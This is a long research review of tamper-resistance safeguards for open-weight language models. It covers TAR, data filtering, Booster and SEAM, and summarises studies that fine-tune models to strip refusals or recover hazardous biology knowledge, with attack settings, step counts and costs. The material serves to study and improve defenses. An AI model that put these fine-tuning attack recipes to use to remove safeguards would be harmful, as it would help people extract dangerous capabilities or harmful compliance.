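The idea of gradient obfuscation comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model make a mistake. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine recent defenses and found that seven relied on gradient obfuscation. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Some of these defenses used operations that have no useful gradient, some added randomness, and some made gradients explode or vanish.

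A model in a sharp or flat region belongs to the last of these groups, so the explanations overlap. But in the one-dimensional example, the gradient always gives the correct slope and points away from the minimum. An attacker who follows it goes wrong only by taking steps that are too large. Showing that TAR obfuscates gradients in the wider sense requires evidence that the knowledge is still in the model and that gradients fail to reveal it.

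There is good evidence that the hazardous knowledge is still in the TAR model. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the model only on its retain set, which contains none of the text TAR was meant to make it forget. With their gentler schedule, this recovered much of the model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried the same data with their own settings, the score stayed at 24%. The retain set is unlikely to have taught the model so much hazardous biology from scratch, so the attack must mostly have uncovered what the model already knew.

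Attacks that use no gradients are another way to check for obfuscation. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, a 2026 paper, reports that such attacks succeeded 16% to 97% of the time against TAR and a defense called SEAM, compared with less than 10% for the safeguards alone. The paper attributes this to harmful knowledge that the safeguards never removed. The result is consistent with obfuscation but doesn't prove it, because a safeguard trained only against fine-tuning may simply be weak against other kinds of attack.

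Noise is the least likely form of obfuscation here. If TAR made the gradients from small batches noisy, an attacker could get a more accurate gradient by averaging over more examples. But doubling the batch size did not help the attackers in TAR's own tests, where the biology score stayed at 26% or below. Rosati and colleagues also tried larger batches and averaging over several batches, and found that most defenses worked about as well as before.

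Vanishing gradients may still play a part once the attack has damaged the model. In the long attack that Tamirisa and colleagues plotted, the loss leveled off above 7, roughly the loss of a model that has learned how common each token is but ignores the preceding text. A model in that state may have lost the internal signals that an attacker needs to restore the model's knowledge.

### Narrow sampling rewards whatever works

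If narrow sampling is to blame, TAR should best resist attackers like the simulated ones, and adding a missing kind of attacker to the simulation should repair the weakness. In tests without the data-order fault, adding the dataset-switching attacker lowered the biology score after attacks of that kind from 58.7% to 29.7%. The addition also helped against other kinds of attackers. The average score over all 26 test attackers fell from 44.9% to 35.2%, so the average for the 24 that didn't switch datasets must have fallen from about 44% to 36%.

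TAR's outer loop only measures how badly a simulated attack ends for the attacker, so it rewards any defense that worsens that result. The defense could remove the knowledge or use a trick that depends on the attacker's learning rate. Narrow sampling doesn't explain how TAR defeats the attackers it does defeat.

The one-dimensional example shows how strongly training can favor such a trick. Suppose the defender can adjust the curvature and simulates only five-step attacks that start at x = 1 with a learning rate of 0.1. The table shows the final loss for this attacker and for one with a learning rate of 0.01, whom the defender never simulates.

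| Curvature | Loss before attack | Simulated attacker, rate 0.1 | Other attacker, rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7.5 | 0.007 | 1.5 |
| 21 | 10.5 | 27 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 15 | 15,360 | 0.4 |

As the curvature rises from 15 to 30, the simulated attack goes from succeeding almost perfectly to failing badly, while the other attacker's final loss falls. A defender who looked only at the simulated attack would think the defense had become much stronger, even though the model had become easier for the other attacker to attack.

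TAR's biology attackers used only two learning rates, one twice the other, so a defense that made attackers overshoot could work against both. Deng and colleagues gave SOPHON's simulated attackers five learning rates, the highest 10,000 times the lowest, and a single degree of sharpness is much less likely to work across that range. SOPHON held up at low learning rates and failed mainly in long attacks. Its simulated attacks lasted only 50 steps, so both defenses were weak against attacks that their simulations barely covered. But SOPHON and TAR differ in so many other ways that this comparison is only suggestive.

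### Short horizons and first-order gradients

Short simulated attacks can mislead even a defender who samples attackers widely. In the two-dimensional valley, at a learning rate of 0.01, an attacker still has 53% of the error in y left after 64 steps, but less than 1% after 500. A defender who stops at step 64 can't tell whether the attack is failing or merely slow. A defense that only delays the attack will therefore pass in the outer loop, and it may well be easier to produce than permanent protection. Favoring whatever looks good early on is known as short-horizon bias.

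Zloczower and colleagues describe a similar possible mechanism for defenses that try to stop a model from learning harmful behavior. The released model may sit on a nearly flat stretch of the harmful loss, where the attack makes little progress until continued training moves the model to a steeper part. They don't claim that every such defense works this way. When TAR's developers lengthened the simulated attacks from 8 steps to 64, the loss plateau lasted longer, as one would expect if the defense delays an attack in proportion to the length of the simulated ones.

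The number of steps the simulated attacker takes can also vary between versions of the same method. According to *TamperBench*, another research group's implementation of TAR simulates one step of plain gradient descent, while the original simulates 64 steps of AdamW. A poor result reported for TAR may therefore come from a version trained against a much weaker simulated attack.

The first-order gradient adds its own bias. TAR treats the attacker's total change to the weights, Δ, as fixed and looks for starting weights θ such that the model is useless at θ + Δ, while the retain loss trains the model to work well at θ. A 64-step attack makes Δ small, so the model has to go from useful to useless over a very short distance. This can push the weights towards a point where performance drops steeply, even though the defender never calculates a second derivative.

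That drop only has to lie in the direction of Δ. An attacker who uses LoRA or a different optimizer changes the weights differently and may miss the drop. Δ also goes out of date as the defender changes the starting weights, so *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026), which uses a similar shortcut to train image models to resist tampering, recalculates Δ every epoch.

### The precedent in adversarial examples

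Researchers studying adversarial examples have already seen a defense that worked only against the attack used in training. In adversarial training, the defender alters each training image to fool the model, then trains the model to classify the altered image correctly. The method that needs the least compute changes the image in a single step along the gradient, while stronger attacks take many smaller steps.

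Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better than Free*, showed that training against one-step attacks could work nearly as well as training against attacks that take much more computation. But sometimes the model's accuracy against multi-step attacks fell to zero within about one epoch, although it still did very well against the one-step attack. They could detect this failure, which they called catastrophic overfitting, with little computation by regularly running a multi-step attack on a few training images. They could then stop training when accuracy dropped.

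In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the gradient in the collapsed models no longer pointed in a consistent direction around each image, so a single step along it was a poor attack. In their tests, a penalty that kept the gradients aligned prevented the collapse. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-Step Adversarial Training* (2021), Kim, Lee and Lee found that the models often withstood the full step but failed against a smaller one in the same direction. They fixed this by choosing a suitable step size for each image.

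TAR's biology model failed in a similar way. In both cases, the defender trained against steps of a certain size, and the model resisted those steps but not smaller ones. The defender's own simulated attack did not reveal this weakness in either case.

The analogy has limits, though. TAR's simulated attackers take 64 steps, so they are less crude than a one-step attack on an image. Also, nobody seems to have shown a sudden collapse during TAR's training. Showing one would require testing copies of the model saved along the way against attackers outside the simulation.

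The more important difference is how much the attacker can change. An adversarial image has to stay very close to the original, often within 8 brightness levels out of 255 for each pixel. A multi-step attack can search that small space fairly thoroughly, which is why training against such attacks has given image models real but incomplete robustness. Someone fine-tuning a model, however, can move the weights as far as their computing resources allow, so replacing a crude simulated attack with a better one may help much less than it did for images.

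### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations predict different results when an attacker changes one thing at a time. The next table compares those predictions with the results for TAR so far.

| Change to the attack | Sharp region | Flat region | Noisy gradients | Result for TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller steps | Helps | Slows the attack | May help | Helped in Tamirisa and colleagues' biology tests; slowed the attack in Rosati and colleagues' |
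| Gentler start | Helps | Little effect | Little effect | Helped |
| Larger batches | Little effect | Little effect | Helps | Little effect |
| Slightly higher curvature | Hurts | Helps | Little effect | Faster attacks, but some runs broke the model |

The conflicting results for smaller steps are the most useful to resolve. A tester could attack the same TAR weights at many learning rates, adjusting the number of steps so that the learning rate times the number of steps stays the same. If only the attacks with large steps fail, the model is in a sharp region. If all of them succeed or fail together, the outcome depends on how far the attack moves the weights.

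Testers could also measure curvature directly. Standard methods use repeated gradient calculations to estimate the largest eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives without computing the full matrix, which would be impossibly large for an eight-billion-parameter model. Comparing these values before and after TAR's training, and again during the first steps of an attack, would test Qi and colleagues' suspicion. Recording how far AdamW moves the weights at each step would show whether the early spike slows the rest of the attack.

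To test the effect of the first-order shortcut, researchers would need a model small enough to make computing exact derivatives practical. They would train two copies against the same simulated attackers, one with exact gradients and one with first-order gradients, and compare them on attackers not used in training. To test the effect of the horizon separately, they would change only the length of the simulated attacks.

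To test the effect of narrow sampling, one could train several defenses that differ only in how many learning rates the simulated attackers use, then measure the held-out results and the curvature. If a wider range improves the results and raises the curvature, the defender has probably extended the same trick to smaller steps, as in the example where blocking two learning rates required a curvature above 40. If the results improve but the curvature falls, the model is resistant for some other reason.

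## August 2025: removing knowledge compared with guarding it

Simulating more kinds of attacker would fix TAR only if the defender could eventually cover every kind that matters. A more pessimistic explanation for TAR's failures is that it leaves the hazardous knowledge in the weights and only makes it harder to reach. If so, training against each new simulated attacker would hide the knowledge from one more kind of attack, and a real attacker would only need to find a kind the defender had missed. The alternative is to keep the knowledge out of the model from the start. In August 2025, researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford reported that language models trained on filtered data withstood far longer attacks than models with safeguards added afterwards.

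### Hidden or absent?

A low WMDP score doesn't distinguish a model that never learned a fact from one that can't currently use it, because both may give the same wrong answer. Qi and colleagues suggest training a low-scoring model on data without the blocked material. If the model then answers correctly, it must have known the answers already.

Fine-tuning TAR's biology model on its retain set, about 42,000 harmless biology texts, restored most of its WMDP accuracy. 1,000 steps were enough with either TAR's own program or a standard training library. RepNoise failed a similar test, in which training on only 100 harmless examples largely restored the model's willingness to answer harmful questions.

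The TAR result would be stronger if Qi and colleagues had used the same texts to train a control model that was equally capable but had never learned the blocked material. Harmless biology could teach some of the answers, and any training might restore the model's test-taking skill, which can raise WMDP scores considerably. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, and that three language models scored 50% to 55% when shown only the answer choices. But an undefended Llama model scores about 70%, and the TAR model recovered most of the way to that level, which shortcuts alone probably can't explain.

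### A different prompt format

Qi and colleagues raised the score of TAR's first released biology model without any training. The model scored 24.0% on the standard test, which compares only the four answer letters. When they put the same questions in Llama's usual chat format, the model mostly answered in sentences, so human readers and GPT-4o picked out its choices, and over 45% were correct. Adding the beginning-of-text marker raised the score to 39.8% even with the standard scoring.

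TAR's developers blamed the biology texts mistakenly left in the retain set, which had probably led the training to preserve biology along with general ability. After they removed those texts, the second version scored 24% to 28% with or without the chat format and the opening marker. However, its answers to harmless biology questions were much less fluent than the first version's.

A score of 45% is weak evidence of biology knowledge, since choosing the longest answer would achieve it. It does show that the standard scoring understated what the first model could do. The second version passed this check, but it is the one that regained its accuracy from the retain set. A model can therefore score near chance in several prompt formats while the knowledge is still in its weights.

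### Leaving the material out

To measure how much knowledge a safeguard leaves behind, testers need to compare the safeguarded model with one of similar general ability that never learned the material. Henderson and colleagues used a network with random weights, but that network also lacks ordinary language ability, so their comparison counts this ability as part of the attacker's head start. Filtering the material out of the training data produces a better comparison model, which may also work as a safeguard.

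O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, without simulating an attacker. To find the documents to remove, they had a language model extract technical terms from about 15,000 papers in WMDP's biology forget set, which gave a list of 6,178 terms after checking. They flagged any document containing at least two of these terms. The strong filter removed all flagged documents, between 8% and 9% of the total. The weak filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but for the last 50 billion a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents and let some back in. The filtered models saw some of the remaining text twice so that all models trained on the same number of tokens.

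The list caught 98% of the relevant documents in a labeled sample, but about half of the documents it flagged were irrelevant. The next table shows the models' scores before any attack, in percent. The multiple-choice column leaves out 405 questions that all three language models had answered from the choices alone. In the separate-answer test, the model rates each answer without seeing the others. Guessing scores 25%.

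| Model | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, separate answers | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

Filtering lowered MMLU scores by at most 1.7 points, while TAR's biology safeguard lowered them by 12.6. Filtering also used less than 1% of the computation that training did. TAR can start from a finished model, but a developer has to choose filtering before training, which took about 15,600 processor-hours for each of these models.

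The filtered models still scored 9 or 10 points above guessing on the multiple-choice questions, though not on the separate-answer test. They may have learned some of the knowledge elsewhere, or test-taking skill may still help on the remaining questions.

### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with two safeguards that developers add after training. The first, circuit breaking, trains small matrices added to the model so that its activations on forget-set text become unrelated to the original ones, while its activations on other text stay the same. The second combines circuit breaking with latent adversarial training, in which a simulated attacker alters the model's activations to bring out the blocked behavior and the model learns to resist.

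The attackers fine-tuned each model on two passes through the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set. This took 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, far more than in the earlier tests that O'Brien and colleagues reviewed. Two runs trained all the weights and two used LoRA. The filtered models resisted these attacks best, by more than a factor of ten over the other safeguards, though the paper shows the scores only as curves. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) describe the 10,000 steps as roughly what an attacker needs to recover the lost performance, so filtering is better understood as delaying attackers than as stopping them.

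Another experiment tests more directly whether the knowledge was hidden or absent. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the blocked material. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, with or without the adversarial training, but the filtered models' biology scores did not change. One would expect this result if circuit breaking hides knowledge and filtering prevents the model from acquiring it. The experiment only partly supplies the control missing from the TAR test, because Wikipedia articles are less likely than biology texts to teach the answers.

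### Supplying the information in the prompt

A model trained on filtered data can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, then tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstract, so combining it with filtering gave broader protection. But no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

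O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right document can read it without the model's help. The weakness still matters if the attacker can't understand the document or needs the model to combine many of them. Someone who serves a model over the internet can even benefit from the weakness, by giving only trusted users access to a database of the missing material.

The researchers also tried teaching the model false biology by adding rewritten papers full of errors to the last part of training. This gave no clear improvement over filtering alone, and it often raised the model's biology scores. They suspect that the rewritten papers made the model familiar enough with biological language to exploit shortcuts in the test.

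### How far the comparison with TAR goes

O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their tests because it takes a lot of computation, is delicate to train, and had already been found by others to resist fine-tuning poorly and damage the model. They consider circuit breaking with latent adversarial training similar to TAR, except that its simulated attacker changes activations instead of weights. That difference matters a lot here because TAR's weaknesses depended on how its attackers changed the weights.

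The models also differ. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 27 times as many tokens as *Deep Ignorance* used for its unfiltered model, and Llama 3 scores about 70% on the full set of biology questions, compared with 53% for that model. The weaker model had less knowledge to remove, and a more capable one might work out more of the missing material from related subjects.

The attacks on the filtered models were long but not very varied. All four runs used a learning rate of 0.00002, whereas TAR failed when attackers changed the learning rate, the schedule or the choice of weights. The LoRA runs may have been especially weak, since LoRA works best at much higher rates. So the experiment shows that filtering can make an ordinary attack take much longer, but it is much weaker evidence about the worst-case gap.

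The two defenses can be compared more reliably by what an attacker needs. By the usual rule of thumb, the 305-million-token attack takes about 14 times as much computation as the 1,000-step attacks on TAR, but still less than a thousandth of what it took to train the model. Computation is therefore a minor obstacle in both cases, but data may be a major one for someone attacking a filtered model, who has to provide the missing knowledge. An attacker could recover TAR's hidden knowledge with harmless texts. WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues expect that truly dangerous material would be harder to collect. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that an attacker who already has suitable data could undo the filtering for less than $100.

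### Why filtering suits knowledge better than refusal

Specific scientific facts appear in a small share of documents, and a model that never sees those documents is unlikely to guess them. Complying with a harmful request doesn't depend on any particular document, because a model that has learned to follow instructions can follow harmful ones too, and fine-tuning only has to make it more likely to do so. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest that filtering can block knowledge but not propensities, such as complying with harmful requests or writing abusive text. Other researchers had found that filtering out toxic text could make a model easier to jailbreak, perhaps because a model has to see some harmful content in training to recognize it.

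To check this, O'Brien and colleagues attacked two 1.7-billion-parameter models that another group had trained, one of them on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. After about 1,200 steps of fine-tuning on harmful answers, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the other. It was much more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers. These models are small, but the result fits the explanation. It also means a developer who wants a model to keep refusing still has to guard that behavior, which TAR did poorly.

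### Later tests of filtered models

Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein language models, which learn patterns in the amino acid sequences that make up proteins. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data without viral proteins. This made the models worse on viral proteins and hardly affected the rest, and the effect grew with model size. Fine-tuning on the missing protein families restored almost all the lost performance, for at most about $80 of processor time. Recovery took 4.1 to 4.6 × 10¹⁸ operations for a model with 650 million parameters and 14 to 24 × 10¹⁸ for the largest. Much of that increase comes from the extra computation each training step takes in a larger model.

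In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) question whether missing information is what slows the attacker. They prove that a model can learn missing knowledge very quickly. Suppose a model predicts aX, where X is either 1 or −1 and the right answer is X. The model starts with a = 0, so its output contains no information about the answer. The loss is ½(a − 1)² and its gradient at zero is −1, so an attacker who supplies a single example can reach the perfect model, a = 1, in one step at a learning rate of 1.

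They also retested the models from *Deep Ignorance*. Different weights can compute the same function, but gradient descent takes a different path from each. They changed the filtered model's weights so that it learned faster and the unfiltered model's weights so that it learned more slowly, without changing either model's outputs. Then they fine-tuned each version on WMDP biology questions for 293 steps. The table gives percent accuracy on 100 questions kept out of training, averaged over three runs.

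| Model | Original weights | Rewritten weights |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 60.0 | 42.7 |
| Strong filter | 45.3 | 54.0 |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering's apparent resistance is an artifact of how the weights are written. Their results show that a single attack recipe can rank two models misleadingly, but seem too weak to support their conclusion. An attacker would use the faster version of each model, which leaves the unfiltered one six points ahead, a difference well within the noise of a 100-question test. They also didn't try to speed up the unfiltered model. The attack was short and trained on the full set of WMDP questions, where a model can score 46% by learning to pick the longest answer, so it doesn't show how much biology an attacker would have to teach a filtered model.

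Two other groups have tried to improve on filtering. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) trains a model to concentrate its biology knowledge in certain weights, which the developer then removes. In a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, fine-tuning undid the older unlearning method RMU in 50 steps. The new method resisted fine-tuning better than strict filtering for the first 150 steps, or about 39 million tokens of biology text.

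Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text out of the training data, then used some of it to raise the model's loss on medical text, taking one such step after every 50 ordinary steps. The same objective made training diverge when Tamirisa and colleagues adapted MLAC, but here it barely affected the model's loss on other text. For each model with about a billion parameters, they counted how many tokens of medical papers an attacker needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on such papers. The attacker needed 0.10 million tokens against filtering alone, 0.15 million against filtering plus RMU and 2.09 million against the new method.

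The figure for filtering is about 3,000 times smaller than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two tests measure different things. A model can lower its loss on medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, which takes far less text than learning the facts needed to answer expert questions. Glarou and Jaggi's models were also much smaller.

Their method is harder to classify as removing or guarding knowledge. Filtering probably left some medical knowledge in the model, and the extra steps may have erased it. But those steps may also have made medicine harder to learn, and then the added protection could depend on the attacker's settings, as TAR's did. Glarou and Jaggi did let the attacker use the best learning rate and schedule they found for each model, which is a stronger test than attacking every model with the same settings.

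## February to May 2026: tuned attacks and longer attacks

Qi and colleagues had shown that TAR could fail when an attacker changed a few routine settings, but they tested only two defenses. Two later projects tested many more. *TamperBench*, first posted in February, searched for the most damaging attack settings for each model separately. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in a study first posted in May, attacked each defended model with one recipe and kept training for thousands of steps. Almost every defense failed in both projects. *TamperBench* also comes closest so far to directly testing whether a defense overfits to the attacker its developer had in mind.

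### Forty attempts at each attack

The TamperBench team attacked 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Most were ordinary Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defenses, including TAR. For these five, the team used the weights that each defense's developers had released, so a bad result can't be due to a faulty reimplementation.

They used nine kinds of tampering. Two fine-tune the model on harmless passages from books, to see whether ordinary customization removes safeguards by accident. Three fine-tune it on harmful answers, using full fine-tuning, LoRA, or a French translation of the data. Another three, known as jailbreak-tuning, teach the model to comply whenever a request comes with a certain phrase or framing. The ninth alters the model's internal representation of the prompt without changing the weights.

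The harmfulness score comes from StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with an automatic judge. The judge rates each answer from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer is. To measure general ability, the team used 140 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten choices per question, so guessing scores about 10%.

For each pair of model and attack, a search program made 40 attempts, using earlier results to choose the next settings. It could choose from learning rates across a thousandfold range, attack lengths of up to 1,024 steps, two schedules and three prompt formats. The team then discarded every attempt that lowered the MMLU-Pro score by more than 10% and reported the most harmful of the rest. They did not tune the attack on internal representations, because each run took seven or eight times as much computation as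 a fine-tuning attack. For the 21 models, the other eight attacks required 21 × 8 × 40 = 6,720 runs.

Without the limit on lost ability, the search would often have picked a badly damaged model. The full fine-tuning run that made Qwen3-8B most harmful also lowered its MMLU-Pro score by about 41 points. The judge gives high scores to answers that look compliant and detailed, and a badly damaged model can still produce those. The limit is imprecise, though, because a score near 45% on 140 questions has a standard error of about four points.

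Tuning the attack against each finished model brings the test much closer to the worst case than any average over a fixed list of attacks. TAR's training had simulated refusal attackers at three learning rates for 64 steps, so most of the attackers in this search were not ones it had been trained against. The search also kept only the most successful attacker. A real attacker could afford the same search, since 40 attempts would cost $800 at the $20 a run assumed earlier.

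The results are still only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve. Every fine-tuning attack used the AdamW optimizer, and the search did not vary the warm-up, although a gentler start had helped make Qi and colleagues' attacks on TAR reliable. In a separate LoRA experiment, AdamW gave stronger attacks than two other optimizers, but the team ran that test on an undefended Llama model. The best optimizer may be different for a defended model, as SOPHON's developers found when Adadelta succeeded where Momentum had failed.

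### Average and worst-case scores

For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 while staying within the limit on lost ability. The smaller models scored somewhat lower than the larger ones but refused about as rarely. After malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen base model averaged 0.76 and refused 12% of requests, while the largest averaged 0.84 and refused 10%. The smallest model scored lower because its answers were less specific and less convincing, not because it resisted the attacks better.

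Average and worst-case results also differed widely for the defended models. In the benchmark's first version, the most promising defense was Triplet, which trains the model so that its internal representations of harmful requests cluster together. Compared with ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it lowered the average score over the malicious attacks by 0.25 but the worst case by only 0.01, so it would hardly have hindered an attacker who tried several kinds of attack.

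The team later made the attacks stronger. The first version used 64 harmful examples for LoRA fine-tuning, and only 2% of the jailbreak-tuning data was harmful. In the current version, every malicious attack trains on 1,350 examples, all of the jailbreak-tuning data is harmful, and the search allows longer runs. Triplet's advantage on the average is now 0.06, though this figure comes from a second automatic judge and may not be strictly comparable. TAR's advantage in the worst case fell from 0.21 to 0.12.

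### TAR under a tuned attack

That reduction of 0.12 is for the weights TAR's developers released. TAR did better on average. By the second judge's scores, malicious attacks left the TAR model at 0.41 and the ordinary Llama model at 0.76. The attacked TAR model still refused 38% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the ordinary one, so badly written answers don't fully explain the difference. None of the other four defended models refused noticeably more often than the ordinary model. TAR's training against simulated attackers therefore made refusal last longer under many attacks, but an attacker who searched could still find one that worked.

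The TAR model had lost much of its general ability before any attack. It scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, while the undefended model scored 0.45. Part of the gap came from formatting, because in 22% of its responses the TAR model failed to give the letter of an answer and often wrote out the answer's text instead. When the team had a language model grade the responses by their meaning, the score rose to 0.24. Formatting therefore accounts for about 6 of the 27 points, and wrong answers account for the rest.

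A score this low also makes the limit on lost ability hard to apply. A further drop of ten points would leave the model scoring below chance, while a drop of a tenth of its score is only two or three questions out of 140. Either way, the attacker ends up with a model that complies with harmful requests but isn't much good at anything. An attacker who wanted competent help would do better to attack the undefended version, which would also be more useful to honest users.

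The team also ran TAR themselves on three models, using code copied from the original. On one model, average harmfulness after the attacks fell from 0.85 to 0.79. TAR had no effect on the other two. The team had first checked whether their copy worked by testing it against the five refusal attackers from the TAR paper, where it lowered the average score from 0.760 to 0.717. Tamirisa and colleagues had also reported only a modest gain against those attackers, so a small effect is about what one would expect from TAR's refusal training. The lack of any effect on two models is harder to interpret, because TAR has many settings and those that suit one model may not suit another.

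### Tuning a defense against a weakened attacker

None of these results directly shows that a defense was fitted to a particular attacker. Showing that requires choosing a defense with one attacker in mind and then testing it against another. TamperBench did this with two defenses that simulate an attack.

One was Booster, which simulates a single step of harmful fine-tuning and penalizes the progress the attacker makes in that step. If L_h is the loss on harmful answers, g is its gradient and α is the size of the step, the penalty is

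L_h(θ) − L_h(θ − αg/‖g‖) ≈ α‖g‖

When the step is small, Booster penalizes the length of the harmful gradient, which flattens the harmful loss around the released weights. The other defense was TAR-V, the version of TAR that simulates one step instead of 64.

The experiment went as follows:

1. Find the settings with which a deliberately weakened attack does best against the undefended model.
2. Train the defense up to 30 times with different settings, such as the learning rate, the amount of harmful data and, for Booster, the weight of the penalty. A search program looks for the version that is least harmful after the weakened attack.
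3. Attack the chosen model with the strong attack.

The tuned defenses did well against the weakened attacker. The harmfulness score after the attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07 with Booster on Qwen3-8B and from 0.39 to 0.22 with TAR-V on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But every tuned defense scored 0.82 or more against the strong attacker.

Booster gained 0.49 against the attacker used to choose its settings, but it can't have gained more than 0.18 against the strong attacker, because the scale ends at 1. The same reasoning doesn't show a drop for TAR-V, which gained only 0.17 against the weakened attacker. A rougher comparison for both defenses uses the benchmark's first version, where the undefended models scored 0.87 and 0.88 in the worst case. Compared with those scores, a defended score of 0.82 would mean a gain of about 0.05 at most. The attacks have changed since then, mostly in ways that would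 raise the undefended scores, so the gain could be slightly larger.

The developer can overfit to particular attackers at two stages. In training, the outer loop adjusts the weights to defeat the simulated attacker. The developer then compares several trained models and keeps the one that does best against a test attacker, which also fits the defense to the test attacker, even though that attacker was not used in training. TAR's developers did something similar by hand when they changed the simulated attackers after one of their own test attacks succeeded.

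The strong attacker was stronger as well as different, so the defense may have failed because it was too weak, not because it had overfitted. A defense that makes attacks only a little harder will stop a weak attacker and fail against a strong one. To separate the two explanations, testers would need a third attacker that does about as much damage to the undefended model as the weakened one but works differently. If the tuned defense stopped the weakened attacker and not this one, its protection would have to be specific to the attacker it was tuned on. Tuning the defense against the strong attacker would also help. If no setting worked, the method itself would be too weak, and choosing a better attacker during development would not fix it.

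There is some reason to think that Booster, at least, is simply too weak. Like Booster, Nguyen and colleagues' BECON penalizes progress in one small simulated step, and it failed against attackers who took larger steps or trained for longer. A flat region is limited in size, and a search over a thousandfold range of learning rates is likely to find steps large enough to leave it.

### The attacker each defense assumes

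In May, Zloczower and colleagues posted *One Step to the Side*, which relied on attacks designed to get around the defenses. The current version, from October, is titled *A Few Steps Further* and relies instead on continuing an ordinary attack for longer. It classifies fifteen defenses by the limited attacker each one assumes, and tests six of them.

| What the defense protects against | Tested | Not tested |
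|---|---|---|
| A bounded change to the weights or activations | Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning | T-Vaccine, LoX, AntiDote |
| An attacker who relies on the harmful features present at release | None | RepNoise, KT-IPA |
| A short simulated attack | Booster, CTRAP | MLAC, TAR, Antibody, KT-IPA |
| An attacker who can't break a trained link between harmful progress and general damage | SDD | SEAM |

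KT-IPA appears twice because it combines two methods. The defenses in the first row train the model so that it stays safe, or an unlearned ability stays blocked, under any small enough disturbance. Vaccine, for example, disturbs the activations at every layer during safety training, and SAM-unlearning disturbs the weights. But an attacker can move the weights further than the defender's bound.

The last row depends on a link that holds at the released weights. SEAM trains the model so that the gradient of the harmful loss, g_h, points the opposite way from the gradient of the loss on ordinary tasks, g_c. One harmful step of size α then changes the ordinary loss by about

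−α g_h · g_c

This is positive when the gradients point in opposite directions, so progress on the harmful task makes the model worse at everything else. But both gradients change as the weights move, and the defender isn't there to make them oppose each other again. SDD creates the link through data, by training the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but unrelated text. Undoing this habit is meant to damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

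Zloczower and colleagues also divide the defenses by their intended effect on the attack. Some are meant to keep it stuck near the released weights, and others to let it succeed but destroy the model's general ability in the process. The same kind of simulation can serve either purpose. Booster simulates a harmful step and tries to keep the harmful loss high afterwards, while CTRAP simulates one and trains the resulting model to give a fixed error message in ordinary conversation. MLAC and TAR were meant for the first group, but TAR's attacked models also lost most of their general ability, so the division describes the developers' aims better than the actual effects on the model.

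### Continuing the same attack

The experiment used Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B. Zloczower and colleagues made six defended versions of each model, then attacked these and the original with LoRA at three learning rates, for a total of 84 runs, 72 of them against defended models. Each run made three passes through 9,000 harmful examples (3,375 steps). The researchers tested the model at 21 points during each run, using 1,000 harmful requests that were not in the training data and 600 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and reasoning.

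The harmful examples in the attack came from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful requests and answers, as did the different examples used to build the defenses. Unfamiliar data therefore can't explain much of what followed. The attack also wasn't designed to exploit any particular defense.

In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The StrongREJECT score rose by 0.372 on average, with rises ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. These scores are lower than those in *TamperBench* partly because the requests and the judge differ. Here even an undefended Llama-3.1 reached only 0.528 at the highest learning rate. The six defended versions of that model ended between 0.515 and 0.527, so the defenses made practically no difference after three passes.

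The count of 72 overstates the evidence, because it comes from only 24 defended models, each attacked three times with the same examples in the same order, and each run used a single seed. The count also includes a rise of 0.022, which would matter little to an attacker. The table shows the highest-learning-rate attacks that Zloczower and colleagues single out, most of them for unusual results. General ability is the average accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

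| Model and defense | Harmfulness | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, Vaccine | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | Rose from 0.451 to 0.537 |
| Zephyr, CTRAP | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | Fell from 0.574 to 0.501 |
| Qwen3, VAA | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | Fell from 0.455 to 0.255 |
| Zephyr, VAA | Never above 0.069 | Fell from 0.425 to 0.378 |

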